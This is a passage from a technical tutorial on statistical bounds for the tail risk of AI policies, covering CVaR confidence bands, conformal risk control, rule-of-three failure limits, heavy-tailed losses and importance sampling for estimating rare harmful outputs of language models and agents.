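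VaR is not Lipschitz, but the band still gives an interval for it. With 1,000 rollouts, the VaR at $\beta = 0.05$ lies between the 908th and 993rd sorted losses. This interval may never shrink to a point, however much data is added. Budde and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but any valid band includes values of $F(1)$ slightly below one half, for which the median would be 2. The interval does shrink if the distribution function is continuous and keeps rising around the quantile.

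### A sharper upper limit for CVaR

A safety evaluator mostly needs to know how high the CVaR could be, so only one side of the band matters. For $\delta$ up to 0.5, the one-sided inequality gives a slightly smaller width, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.039 for 1,000 rollouts. The worst curve in the band moves probability $\varepsilon$ from the smallest losses to the largest possible loss, $b$. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to bound a mean reward, moving the probability to the lowest reward instead.

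For CVaR, the worst $\beta$ share of outcomes then consists of a share $\varepsilon$ at $b$, with the worst observed losses filling the remaining $\beta - \varepsilon$. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write the resulting limit in a readable form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\, b + \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\right)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\beta-\varepsilon} \qquad \text{if } \varepsilon < \beta.$$

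Suppose that 950 of 1,000 losses are at most 0.2, and the other 50 are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. The estimated CVaR at $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.4. The upper limit is 0.90, a weighted average of $b = 1$ (weight 0.77) and the mean of the worst 11 or so losses, 0.55 (weight 0.23). That is better than $0.4 + 0.86$, which is above the maximum, but the assumed value of $b$ accounts for most of the limit.

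Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\beta$, the moved probability fills the whole tail and the limit is $b$, which the evaluator already knew before running any rollouts. At $\delta = 0.05$, this happens with fewer than about 600 rollouts for the worst 5%, and fewer than about 15,000 for the worst 1%.

When $\beta + \varepsilon \le 1$, the lower limit discards the worst $\varepsilon$ share of observed losses and averages the next $\beta$ share. It doesn't depend on $b$, so it can show that a policy is dangerous even when the largest possible loss is unknown.

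Another approach bounds CVaR directly, without going through a band. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, set out a 2007 result by Brown alongside the band-based limit, which Thomas and Learned-Miller derived in 2019. Brown's limit adds

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\beta n}}$$

to the estimate, where $a$ is the smallest possible loss. Because $\beta$ is under the square root, this limit copes better with small tails. If all 1,000 losses were very close to 0, it would be about 0.64 at $\beta = 0.05$, against 0.77 for the band. At $\delta = 0.05$ the band-based limit is always at least as tight when $\beta$ is above about 0.07, and below that the answer depends on the data. In the example with an estimate of 0.4, Brown's limit is above 1 and the band wins.

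Brown's result also requires a continuous distribution of losses, which rules out pass/fail scores and any test in which many runs have a loss of exactly 0. Neither formula gives the actual rate at which the error shrinks, which the next section covers.

### Why the assumed maximum matters

All these upper limits depend on $b$, and removing that dependence requires another assumption. Consider a policy that loses $M$ hours in one run out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise. A test of 1,000 rollouts will miss the bad outcome about 90% of the time. The true mean loss is $M/10{,}000$, which could be arbitrarily large because a test with no losses puts no upper limit on $M$.

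The choice of $b$ can therefore matter more than the data. Suppose 1,000 rollouts give an average of 12 hours for the worst 6.1% of runs. If no run can lose more than 40 hours, the upper limit on the CVaR at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 23 hours. If the maximum is 400 hours, the same rollouts give a limit of about 162 hours.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) stated that their upper limit did not depend on the variable's upper bound. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader noticed the error. The limit does not depend on the *lower* bound, so it performs well when very small values are possible but rare.

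Results for rewards can mislead in a similar way. Budde and colleagues prove that their intervals for CVaR shrink even when no upper bound is known, but their CVaR averages the lowest outcomes of a quantity that cannot be negative. In one of their tests, 1,000 simulations gave an interval from 7.28 to 9.21 for the average of the lowest 30%, and from 11.82 to infinity for the mean. An evaluator of losses needs the average of the highest outcomes, which have no known upper bound.

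Prashanth and Bhat replace the maximum with an assumption about how quickly large losses become rare. They measure the error of the estimated curve by the area between it and the true curve, called the Wasserstein distance, instead of by the largest gap in height. The error in CVaR is at most that area divided by $\beta$. A gap of height 0.001 that stretches over a million hours has an area of 1,000, so the area can reveal a danger that is easy to miss from the height alone. To bound the area, they assume either that the tail falls at least as fast as that of a bell curve or an exponential distribution, or that some higher power of the loss has a bounded average. The evaluator has to justify that assumption, and a sample with no extreme losses provides little evidence for it.

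Capping the loss by definition, for example by grading harm from 0 to 10, is often simplest and makes the maximum certain. But the guarantee applies to the grades rather than to the harm itself, and a grade of 10 may include both a ruined week and a ruined company.

### Bands that are narrower in the tail

The DKW band has the same width everywhere, but sampling error is smallest at the two ends of the distribution, so Berk–Jones bands are narrower there. If losses are continuous, the true value of $F$ at the $i$th smallest of $n$ losses follows a Beta$(i, n-i+1)$ distribution, whatever the policy. The method uses this distribution to set a limit on $F$ at each sorted loss, then adjusts the limits so that they all hold at once with probability $1-\delta$.

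The Beta distribution implies with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of future runs will lose no more than the largest of 1,000 observed losses. The one-sided DKW band guarantees only 96.1%. Even the crudest adjustment for covering all 1,000 ranks at once, which divides the 5% equally among them, guarantees 99.0%. If every observed loss were 0, the adjusted bound would limit the CVaR at $\beta = 0.05$ to 0.20, compared with 0.77 from DKW.

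*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses bands of this kind to bound the mean, VaR, CVaR and other rank-weighted measures together. It also introduces truncated versions, which leave out the ranks that a chosen measure doesn't use and apply the whole error allowance to the rest. An evaluator who will report only tail measures should probably use a truncated band, since they don't need a tight limit on the median.

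### Choices that the band does not cover

One band covers any choice of risk measure, but only for one policy and one loss function. Testing 20 policies and reporting the safest gives 20 chances for a policy to look safe by luck. *Quantile Risk Control* corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 policies, the two-sided DKW width grows only from 0.043 to 0.058, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Using several loss functions requires the same correction. If someone reads the transcripts and then changes how they score harm, neither the original band nor the correction applies.

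The inequality also requires the rollouts to be independent. Ten runs on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts make 1,000 runs, but if each prompt gives the same loss on all ten runs, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the correct $\varepsilon$ is 0.136.

Error bands are wider when the rollouts come from another policy and have to be reweighted. Huang and colleagues prove two bands for the clipped estimate. The first has a width of $\sqrt{8w_{\max}^2\ln(4/\delta)/n}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible likelihood ratio. With 1,000 rollouts, a maximum ratio of 5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the width is 0.94. The second depends mainly on the average squared ratio, and its width is 0.32 if that average is 1.5. Their band for the doubly robust estimate is wider than both, although the estimate itself is usually less noisy. They describe finding a tighter band for it as an open problem.

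Finally, the evaluator has to fix the number of rollouts beforehand. Checking the band after every batch and stopping when it looks good makes a false result more likely. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, derive a band that holds at all thresholds and all sample sizes at once. Each new loss splits one of the intervals between earlier losses, and the width at a threshold depends on how many times the interval containing it has been split. For independent continuous losses, this number grows only logarithmically with the number of rollouts. After 1,000 rollouts, their formula gives a half-width of roughly 0.1 at a typical threshold, more than twice that of DKW. The extra width seems acceptable in exchange for being able to stop a dangerous or expensive test early.

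### Normal approximations and conformal tail-risk control

A band that protects every measure is wider than necessary for any single one. If the evaluator has already settled on a measure, a normal approximation gives a much tighter limit. For CVaR, Chen and colleagues estimate the standard error as

$$\frac{s}{\beta\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses after raising every loss below VaR up to VaR. In the example with an estimated CVaR of 0.4, the standard error is 0.032 and the one-sided 95% limit is 0.45, compared with 0.90 from the DKW band.

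Chen and colleagues' method, conformal distortion risk control, uses such limits to control the toxicity of a language model's replies without retraining the model. An automatic scorer rates every candidate reply, and the system may send only replies that score below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the developer collects human ratings for replies to a sample of prompts. At each possible cutoff, the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the replies that cutoff would allow. Raising the cutoff allows more replies, so it can't lower the risk. The developer picks the highest cutoff for which the upper limit on the risk stays within the target at that cutoff and at every lower one.

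This works even if the scorer doesn't agree with people. A bad scorer only makes the system discard more replies before it finds one that passes, and the system declines to answer if none does.

The experiment used 10,000 prompts and replies from Llama 2 7B, with 60% of the prompts used to choose the cutoff and the rest to test it. An existing toxicity model replaced the human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data was the automatic scorer. The researchers compared cutoffs based on the normal approximation, DKW and Berk–Jones. All three kept CVaR within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of replies. The normal approximation came closest to the target and discarded the fewest replies, and its advantage grew as the tail became smaller.

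However, its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the error rate approaches the promised one as the sample grows, and it can fail on a finite sample. Suppose a policy has a loss of 1 in one run out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise, so its true CVaR at $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.02. About 37% of tests with 1,000 rollouts will contain no failures. The standard deviation is then 0, and so is the supposed 95% limit on CVaR. Chen and colleagues assume continuous losses, which excludes this exact case, but losses that are nearly always tiny and occasionally close to 1 cause the same problem. The formula does not account for outcomes missing from the sample, whereas the bands account for them through $b$.

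Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) criticise the method on these grounds in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. They tested it on finding polyps in medical images, labelling objects in photographs and recognising emotions in text. Each trial used 200 examples to choose a setting and 500 to test it. The CVaR of the worst 20% was supposed to stay at or below 0.4 in 90% of trials, but did so in only about 84%.

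That shortfall probably overstates the problem. Chen and colleagues' guarantee applies to the true risk, but Shi and colleagues measured the risk on 500 test examples, which adds sampling error. Even if the normal approximation were perfect, this error alone would reduce the success rate from 90% to about 86%. The remaining two points are better evidence of small-sample failure, and they come from a tail of 40 examples out of 200. The success rate could be much lower with only a handful of examples in the tail.

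The Berk–Jones method, by contrast, was too conservative. It met the target in every trial, but the CVaR averaged less than 0.08 when 0.4 was allowed. On the photographs, it kept the CVaR this low by suggesting an average of 6.8 labels per image, about twice as many as the method Shi and colleagues propose instead.

Occupancy-based quantile risk control rests on a counting argument. The $n$ observed losses divide the range of possible losses into $n+1$ bins. If $m$ future losses come from the same distribution, every possible combination of bin counts is equally likely. For example, the chance that none of the next $m$ runs is worse than the worst of the first $n$ is $n/(n+m)$, or one half when $m = n$. The method draws many such combinations at random, places each future loss at the top of its bin, and calculates the risk measure each time. The upper bound on the risk measure is the value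 that 90% of the results do not exceed.

This guarantee holds for any sample size and applies to the next $m$ runs as well as to the long-run risk. In the three tasks it succeeded in 93% to 96% of trials, with CVaRs much closer to the target than those of Berk–Jones. It still needs an assumed maximum loss, which forms the top of the last bin, and it requires future runs to resemble the test. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the second requirement by adjusting the system as losses arrive, but it controls only the CVaR of the losses that have already occurred, and only over a long enough period.

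## How many rollouts a rare tail needs

### After a clean test

Many safety tests end without a single failure. The failure probability $p$ could still be above zero, but the test does put an upper limit on it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

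This "rule of three" gives a limit of 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs. An evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher. With the same 30,000 runs, the one-sided DKW band from the previous section would give a much looser limit of 0.7%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, for example, contains 520 harmful requests, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

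A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the evaluator wants to rule out, it will complete 30,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 1 in 100,000, it will pass only 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the upper limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the test needs about 47,000 runs. But the policy that fails once in 100,000 runs now passes 92% of the time. The evaluator has to fix both the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before starting.

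Showing that a new model is better than an old one takes even more data. Suppose the old model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the developer believes the new one fails half as often. The probability of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.59 at the old rate and 0.77 at the new one, so a clean result is very weak evidence of improvement. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 6,000 runs without a failure for the result to be twenty times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. Kaur also points out that a single failure can be evidence of a lower failure rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing just one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven.

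### Measuring a small failure rate

Measuring a rate takes far more runs than ruling it out. If $k$ of $n$ runs fail, the estimate $k/n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the test finds. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures.

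| Failure probability | Clean runs needed to rule it out | Runs needed to estimate it to within 10% (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

With fewer runs, the estimate is often zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts a zero estimate as a large error because it misses the true value by 100%.

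The usual normal interval is unreliable when there are only a few failures. After one failure in $n$ runs, its upper end is about $3/n$, while the exact binomial interval extends to $5.6/n$. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, explain that one cannot just check that the sample is large enough, because the check would estimate $np$ from the observed number of failures, and that estimate needs the same approximation that is in doubt. They find that the exact interval is somewhat too wide but always reaches its stated confidence level. For example, ten failures in 10,000 runs give an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the lower end of the exact interval stays at zero until the first harmful output appears.

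Bai and Lam also analyse tests that continue until a fixed number of failures, such as 30. This stopping rule is valid as long as the evaluator uses an interval designed for it. It fixes the relative precision in advance (about 18% for 30 failures) but not the number of runs. A policy that never fails would keep the test running forever, so in practice the evaluator also needs a maximum number of runs.

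### The standard error of CVaR

For graded losses, the error in CVaR follows from the formula that writes the sample CVaR as a minimum over $\xi$. A function is flat at its minimum, so replacing the sample's VaR with the true VaR barely changes the result:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta \approx \mathrm{VaR}_\beta + \frac{1}{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(L_i - \mathrm{VaR}_\beta,\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is a constant plus an average of $n$ independent terms, so its standard error is the one that Chen and colleagues use:

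$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(L - \mathrm{VaR}_\beta,\, 0)\big)}{n}}.$$

This result requires the loss to have a smooth, positive density near VaR and the variance under the square root to be finite (Hong, Hu and Liu, 2014, *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*).

The $1/\beta$ in front makes the error look worse than it is, because the variance also shrinks with $\beta$. The excess over VaR is zero in all but a share $\beta$ of runs. If it has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ within that share, its overall variance is

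$$\beta(s^2 + m^2) - \beta^2 m^2 = \beta\left[s^2 + (1-\beta)m^2\right],$$

and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\beta)\,m^2}{n\beta}}.$$

The denominator $n\beta$ is the number of rollouts in the tail. The $s^2$ term reflects how much the tail losses vary, and the $m^2$ term reflects chance variation in how many rollouts fall in the tail.

If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the excess above any threshold is also exponential with mean 1, so $m = s = 1$. VaR is then $\ln(1/\beta)$, CVaR is $1 + \ln(1/\beta)$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{(2-\beta)/(n\beta)}$.

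| Measure | True value | Rollouts for a 1% relative error | Of which in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CVaR at β = 0.1 | 3.30 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| CVaR at β = 0.01 | 5.61 | 63,000 | 630 |
| CVaR at β = 0.001 | 7.91 | 320,000 | 320 |
| CVaR at β = 0.0001 | 10.21 | 1.9 million | 190 |

Making the tail 100 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.0001, multiplies the number of rollouts needed by about 30. The factor would be 100 for a fixed absolute error, but CVaR nearly doubles, so a 1% relative error allows nearly twice the absolute error.

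The uniform bound in the previous section requires a number of rollouts that grows as $1/\beta^2$, because it allows as much error in the tail as anywhere else. But the share of rollouts that land beyond VaR has a standard error of only about $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. Relative to $\beta$, this error is about $1/\sqrt{n\beta}$, so the number of rollouts needed for a given relative error grows only as $1/\beta$.

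The milder rate also holds without a normal approximation. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, prove a bound for losses with a known range in which $n$ appears only in the product $n\beta$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.01$, their bound requires about 490,000 rollouts to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, whereas the uniform bound requires 7.4 million.

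### When the mean is just as hard

Estimating a mean takes few rollouts only if no rare outcome accounts for much of it. Suppose an agent's ordinary losses are exponential with mean 1, but one run in a million adds a loss of one million. The rare loss adds $10^{-6} \times 10^6 = 1$ to the mean, so the true mean is 2.

A test with 10,000 runs will miss the rare loss 99% of the time. Its estimate will then be close to 1, with a standard error of about 0.01, so the evaluator will report a 95% interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.02. Nothing in the data suggests that the true value is twice as high. In the other 1% of tests, the rare loss occurs and the estimate jumps to about 101.

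The true standard deviation of a single run is about 1,000, so estimating the mean to within 1%, an error of 0.02, takes $(1{,}000/0.02)^2$ runs, or 2.5 billion. Even with a million runs, there is a 37% chance of never seeing the loss that accounts for half of the mean. If the worst harms are large enough, a developer who reports only average harm because tails are hard to measure still needs enough runs to sample the tail.

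### Heavy tails

Exponential losses are also an easy case, because very large ones quickly become rare. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, call a loss light-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially in $t$. A standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, where $P(L > t) = t^{-\lambda}$ for $t \ge 1$. With $\lambda = 2$, doubling $t$ cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter, however large $t$ already is. Harm from an AI agent could plausibly be heavy-tailed, if a mistake that usually destroys one file sometimes destroys a folder and occasionally the whole backup.

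The variance of a Pareto loss is finite only if $\lambda$ is above 2. Even then, the standard error can be misleading. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, simulated samples of 3,250 Pareto losses with $\lambda = 2.2$ and computed the CVaR of the worst 10%. The ordinary estimate was usually close, but in a million repetitions it missed by more than 1 about 13,600 times, and the worst estimate was more than ten times too high. Bartl and Eckstein prove that the chance of a large error here falls no faster than $n^{-1.2}$ as the sample grows, so doubling the sample cuts it by at most a factor of 2.3. A normal approximation suggests that it falls exponentially.

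They propose an estimator that is harder to upset:

1. Compute CVaR from the whole sample.
2. Split the sample into blocks and compute CVaR in each block.
3. Take two quantiles near the middle of the block estimates, such as the 50th and 60th percentiles.
4. If the whole-sample estimate lies outside the range between them, move it to the nearer end.

In the same simulation, this estimator was off by more than 1 about 1,600 times and never by more than 45%. However, every block needs enough rollouts to have its own tail. With the constants in their proof, the guarantee starts at roughly $5{,}000/\beta$ rollouts, or 500,000 for the worst 1%, although they expect that better constants are possible. The method also ignores the size of the largest loss. This helps if that loss was a recording error, but if it really happened, the evaluator should report it alongside the estimate.

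For $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, the mean and CVaR are finite but the variance is infinite, so the standard error formula does not apply. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many rollouts instead of four. If $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and, as *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes, CVaR does not exist, even though any sample still gives a finite estimate.

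Truncated estimators use a cutoff to limit the influence of huge losses. Kagrecha and colleagues replace every loss above the cutoff with the cutoff itself, while Prashanth and colleagues leave such losses out of the sum. For the ten repair times from earlier sections at $\beta = 0.2$, a cutoff of 10 hours would give a CVaR of 7.5 by the first method and 2.5 by the second, compared with 12.5 without truncation. A lower cutoff reduces the variance but increases the bias, which for losses always makes the policy look safer. Both groups therefore raise the cutoff as the sample grows.

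Their guarantees assume a bound on the average of some power of the loss, and can require a very large number of rollouts. Suppose the average squared loss is at most 10, and the evaluator wants CVaR at $\beta = 0.01$ to within 1 hour with 95% confidence. Kagrecha and colleagues' theorem requires a cutoff above 2,000 hours and about 92 billion rollouts, while the normal approximation suggests at most 384,000 rollouts. The proof's constants are probably loose, but much of the gap comes from guarding against rare losses that the normal approximation ignores.

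When tails are heavy, VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR because it depends on how many losses exceed the boundary, not on their size. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) proves error bounds for VaR without any assumption about the tail, but needs one for CVaR. An evaluator who suspects heavy tails could report VaR or the chance of exceeding a few fixed thresholds, and add CVaR as a rough guide to how bad the worst outcomes are.

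### From test runs to deployment

The earlier formula for at least one failure in $k$ runs also applies to a whole deployment. For $Q$ independent uses, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^Q \approx 1 - e^{-pQ}.$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average it produces one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one is 63% in a day and 99.9% in a week.

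Deployments can be much larger than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. ChatGPT received more than 3 billion messages a day when it had about 700 million users, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, and by November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A test of 30,000 runs with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at 3 billion messages a day.

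No feasible number of clean runs can show that a widely used system will probably never fail. To keep the chance of any failure in $Q$ uses below 5%, the failure probability per use, $p$, must be below about $0.051/Q$. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about $58Q$ clean runs, or 58 for every use in deployment. Showing with the same confidence that the expected total is at most one failure still takes $3Q$. This hardly matters for common, repairable failures, because the developer can fix them as they appear. For a failure that must not happen even once, the developer needs evidence other than a count of clean runs.

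Failure rates also differ between queries. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure as $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability of query $i$. If every query is a fresh draw from the same population, the simpler formula is correct when used with the average rate. If a user repeats one query, failures cluster, as in the earlier two-task example. Suppose one query in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the average rate is 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 fresh queries, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If a user picks one query at random and sends it 10,000 times, the chance is only 0.1%, but a user who picks a bad query will almost certainly see about 1,000 failures.

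### What the runs cost

Each rollout has to be scored as well as generated. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful prompts, so each of the five models they tested required 3.13 million replies and as many calls to a judge model. This uncovered failures that smaller tests miss. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the prompts. Over 10,000 random samples per prompt, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For the remaining prompts, a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 is still possible even after 10,000 clean replies.

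Long agent tasks cost far more than chat replies. Suppose a chat reply costs one cent and an hour-long agent task costs 5 dollars, both including the judge call.

| Goal, for a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Runs | Cost for chat replies | Cost for agent tasks | Time for agent tasks, 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule it out | 30,000 | 300 dollars | 150,000 dollars | 30 hours |
| Estimate it to within 10% | 1 million | 10,000 dollars | 5 million dollars | 42 days |

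At these prices, most developers can afford to test chat replies for rare failures, but only the largest can afford precise estimates for long agent tasks.

The judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, a million runs with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produce about 100 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. People can review 1,100 transcripts, so false alarms are manageable. Missed failures are harder to handle because nobody looks at the outputs that pass. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 apparently clean runs instead of 30,000, and the evaluator has to get the 80% figure from another source.

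Spreading the runs over many prompts doesn't make rare outputs easier to see for any one prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output, where a budget of ten outputs gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing one. The paper also notes that a language model's outputs are not always independent. When they aren't, the formulas in this section overstate how much information the runs provide.

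### Choosing a tail the sample can support

A test report can show these limits by listing, next to each score, the number of rollouts that determine it. For a failure probability, this is the number of failures, and for CVaR it is usually $n\beta$. For other rank-weighted measures, the evaluator can apply the effective sample size formula to the rank weights. For example, the expected worst of 100 runs, estimated from 1,000 rollouts, has an effective sample size of about 20.

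The CVaR estimate also becomes biased when $\beta$ is too small. The table shows the average CVaR estimate from samples of 1,000 exponential losses with mean 1.

| β | Rollouts in the tail | True CVaR | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.61 | 5.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 7.91 | 7.49 | 1.28 |
| 0.0001 | less than 1 | 10.21 | 7.49 | 1.28 |

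In the last two rows, the estimate is the largest observed loss. Any smaller $\beta$ would give the same estimate, although the true CVaR keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern that direct sampling leaves fewer observations as the severity threshold rises. They note that OpenAI's simulations of deployment also lose resolution for rare events.

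A reasonable default is to stop at the $\beta$ that leaves about 100 rollouts in the tail, which is the worst 10% of a test with 1,000 rollouts or the worst 1% of a test with 10,000. The number 100 is a judgement call, and fewer would be enough for light-tailed losses like those in the table.

It can also be far too few when most losses are zero. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has 100 rollouts in the worst 1%, but on average only one of them is a failure, and the CVaR depends on that one. With heavy tails, a single loss can also make up most of the CVaR. The 20-hour loss in the ten-rollout sample contributes 80% of the CVaR at $\beta = 0.2$. The evaluator should therefore also report how many losses in the tail are above zero and what share of their total comes from the largest. If there are too few such losses or the largest share is too high, and more runs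 are impractical, the remaining options are to make failures happen more often during testing or to extrapolate from milder losses.

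## Sampling failures more often and weighting them back

When a policy fails too rarely to test directly, an evaluator can instead run a version that fails more often, called a proposal. For a language model, the proposal is a version made more likely to give harmful replies. The evaluator draws rollouts from the proposal, records which ones fail, and uses likelihood ratios to convert the result into a failure probability for the original policy. This method, called importance sampling, relies on the same identity used to score a new agent from an old agent's runs.

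Let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability of a rollout under the target policy and $P_q(\tau)$ its probability under the proposal. The estimate of the target's failure probability $p$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{rollout } i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_\pi(\tau_i)}{P_q(\tau_i)}.$$

Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 rollouts and the proposal fails in 30% of rollouts. If the proposal makes every failure 3,000 times as likely, each failed rollout has a weight of 1/3,000. A test with 500 rollouts will contain about 150 failures, and the estimated failure rate will be close to $150/(500 \times 3{,}000) = 0.0001$.

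### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target policy restricted to its own failures:

$$P_{q^*}(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}}{p}.$$

Every rollout from this proposal fails and has weight $p$, so a single rollout would estimate $p$ exactly. Nobody can use it, because building it requires knowing $p$. But it shows that a good proposal should fail often and keep the target's mix of failures. If the target deletes files ten times as often as it leaks passwords, the proposal should too.

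Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts that correspond to these two aims. Let $r$ be the proposal's failure probability. The variance contributed by one rollout, relative to $p^2$, is

$$\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}.$$

The first term is the relative variance of directly sampling an event with probability $r$. The second depends on $\chi^2$, which measures how unevenly the proposal covers the target's failures. If failures come in several kinds, and all failures of one kind have the same weight, then

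$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{t_k^2}{s_k} - 1,$$

where $t_k$ is the share of the target's failures that are of kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the share of the proposal's. It is zero when the shares match.

The split follows from the weights of the failed rollouts. They average $p/r$, and their mean square is $(p/r)^2(1+\chi^2)$. A share $r$ of rollouts fail, so the mean square over all rollouts is $p^2(1+\chi^2)/r$. Subtracting $p^2$ and then dividing by $p^2$ gives the formula.

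The table applies it to a failure probability of 0.0001.

| Sampling method | $r$ | $\chi^2$ | Relative error with 500 rollouts | Direct rollouts needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0001 | 0 | 447% | 500 |
| Proposal with perfect coverage | 0.3 | 0 | 7% | 2.1 million |
| Proposal with fair coverage | 0.3 | 2 | 13% | 555,000 |
| Proposal with poor coverage | 0.3 | 100 | 82% | 15,000 |

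For example, suppose half of the target's failures are deleted files and half are leaked passwords. If leaks make up 1 in 11 of the proposal's failures, $\chi^2$ is about 2, and if they make up 1 in 400, it is about 100. Making the proposal with fewer leaks fail in 90% of runs instead of 30% would only reduce its error from 82% to 47%. Once a proposal fails reasonably often, an evaluator gains more by improving its coverage than by making it fail even more often.

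### Why good-looking weights can hide missed failures

Coverage is also much harder to check than the failure rate. When leaks make up 1 in 400 of the proposal's failures, 69% of tests with 500 rollouts contain no leak. The evaluator then sees about 150 deleted files, all with the same weight, and estimates the failure probability as 0.00005. That is half the true value, but the usual formula gives a relative error of only 7%.

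The effective sample size of the failed rollouts does not reveal the problem. Their weights are all equal, so it is as high as it can be. The likelihood ratios of all 500 rollouts should average 1, and the missing leaks lower that average by only 0.00005, far too little to notice.

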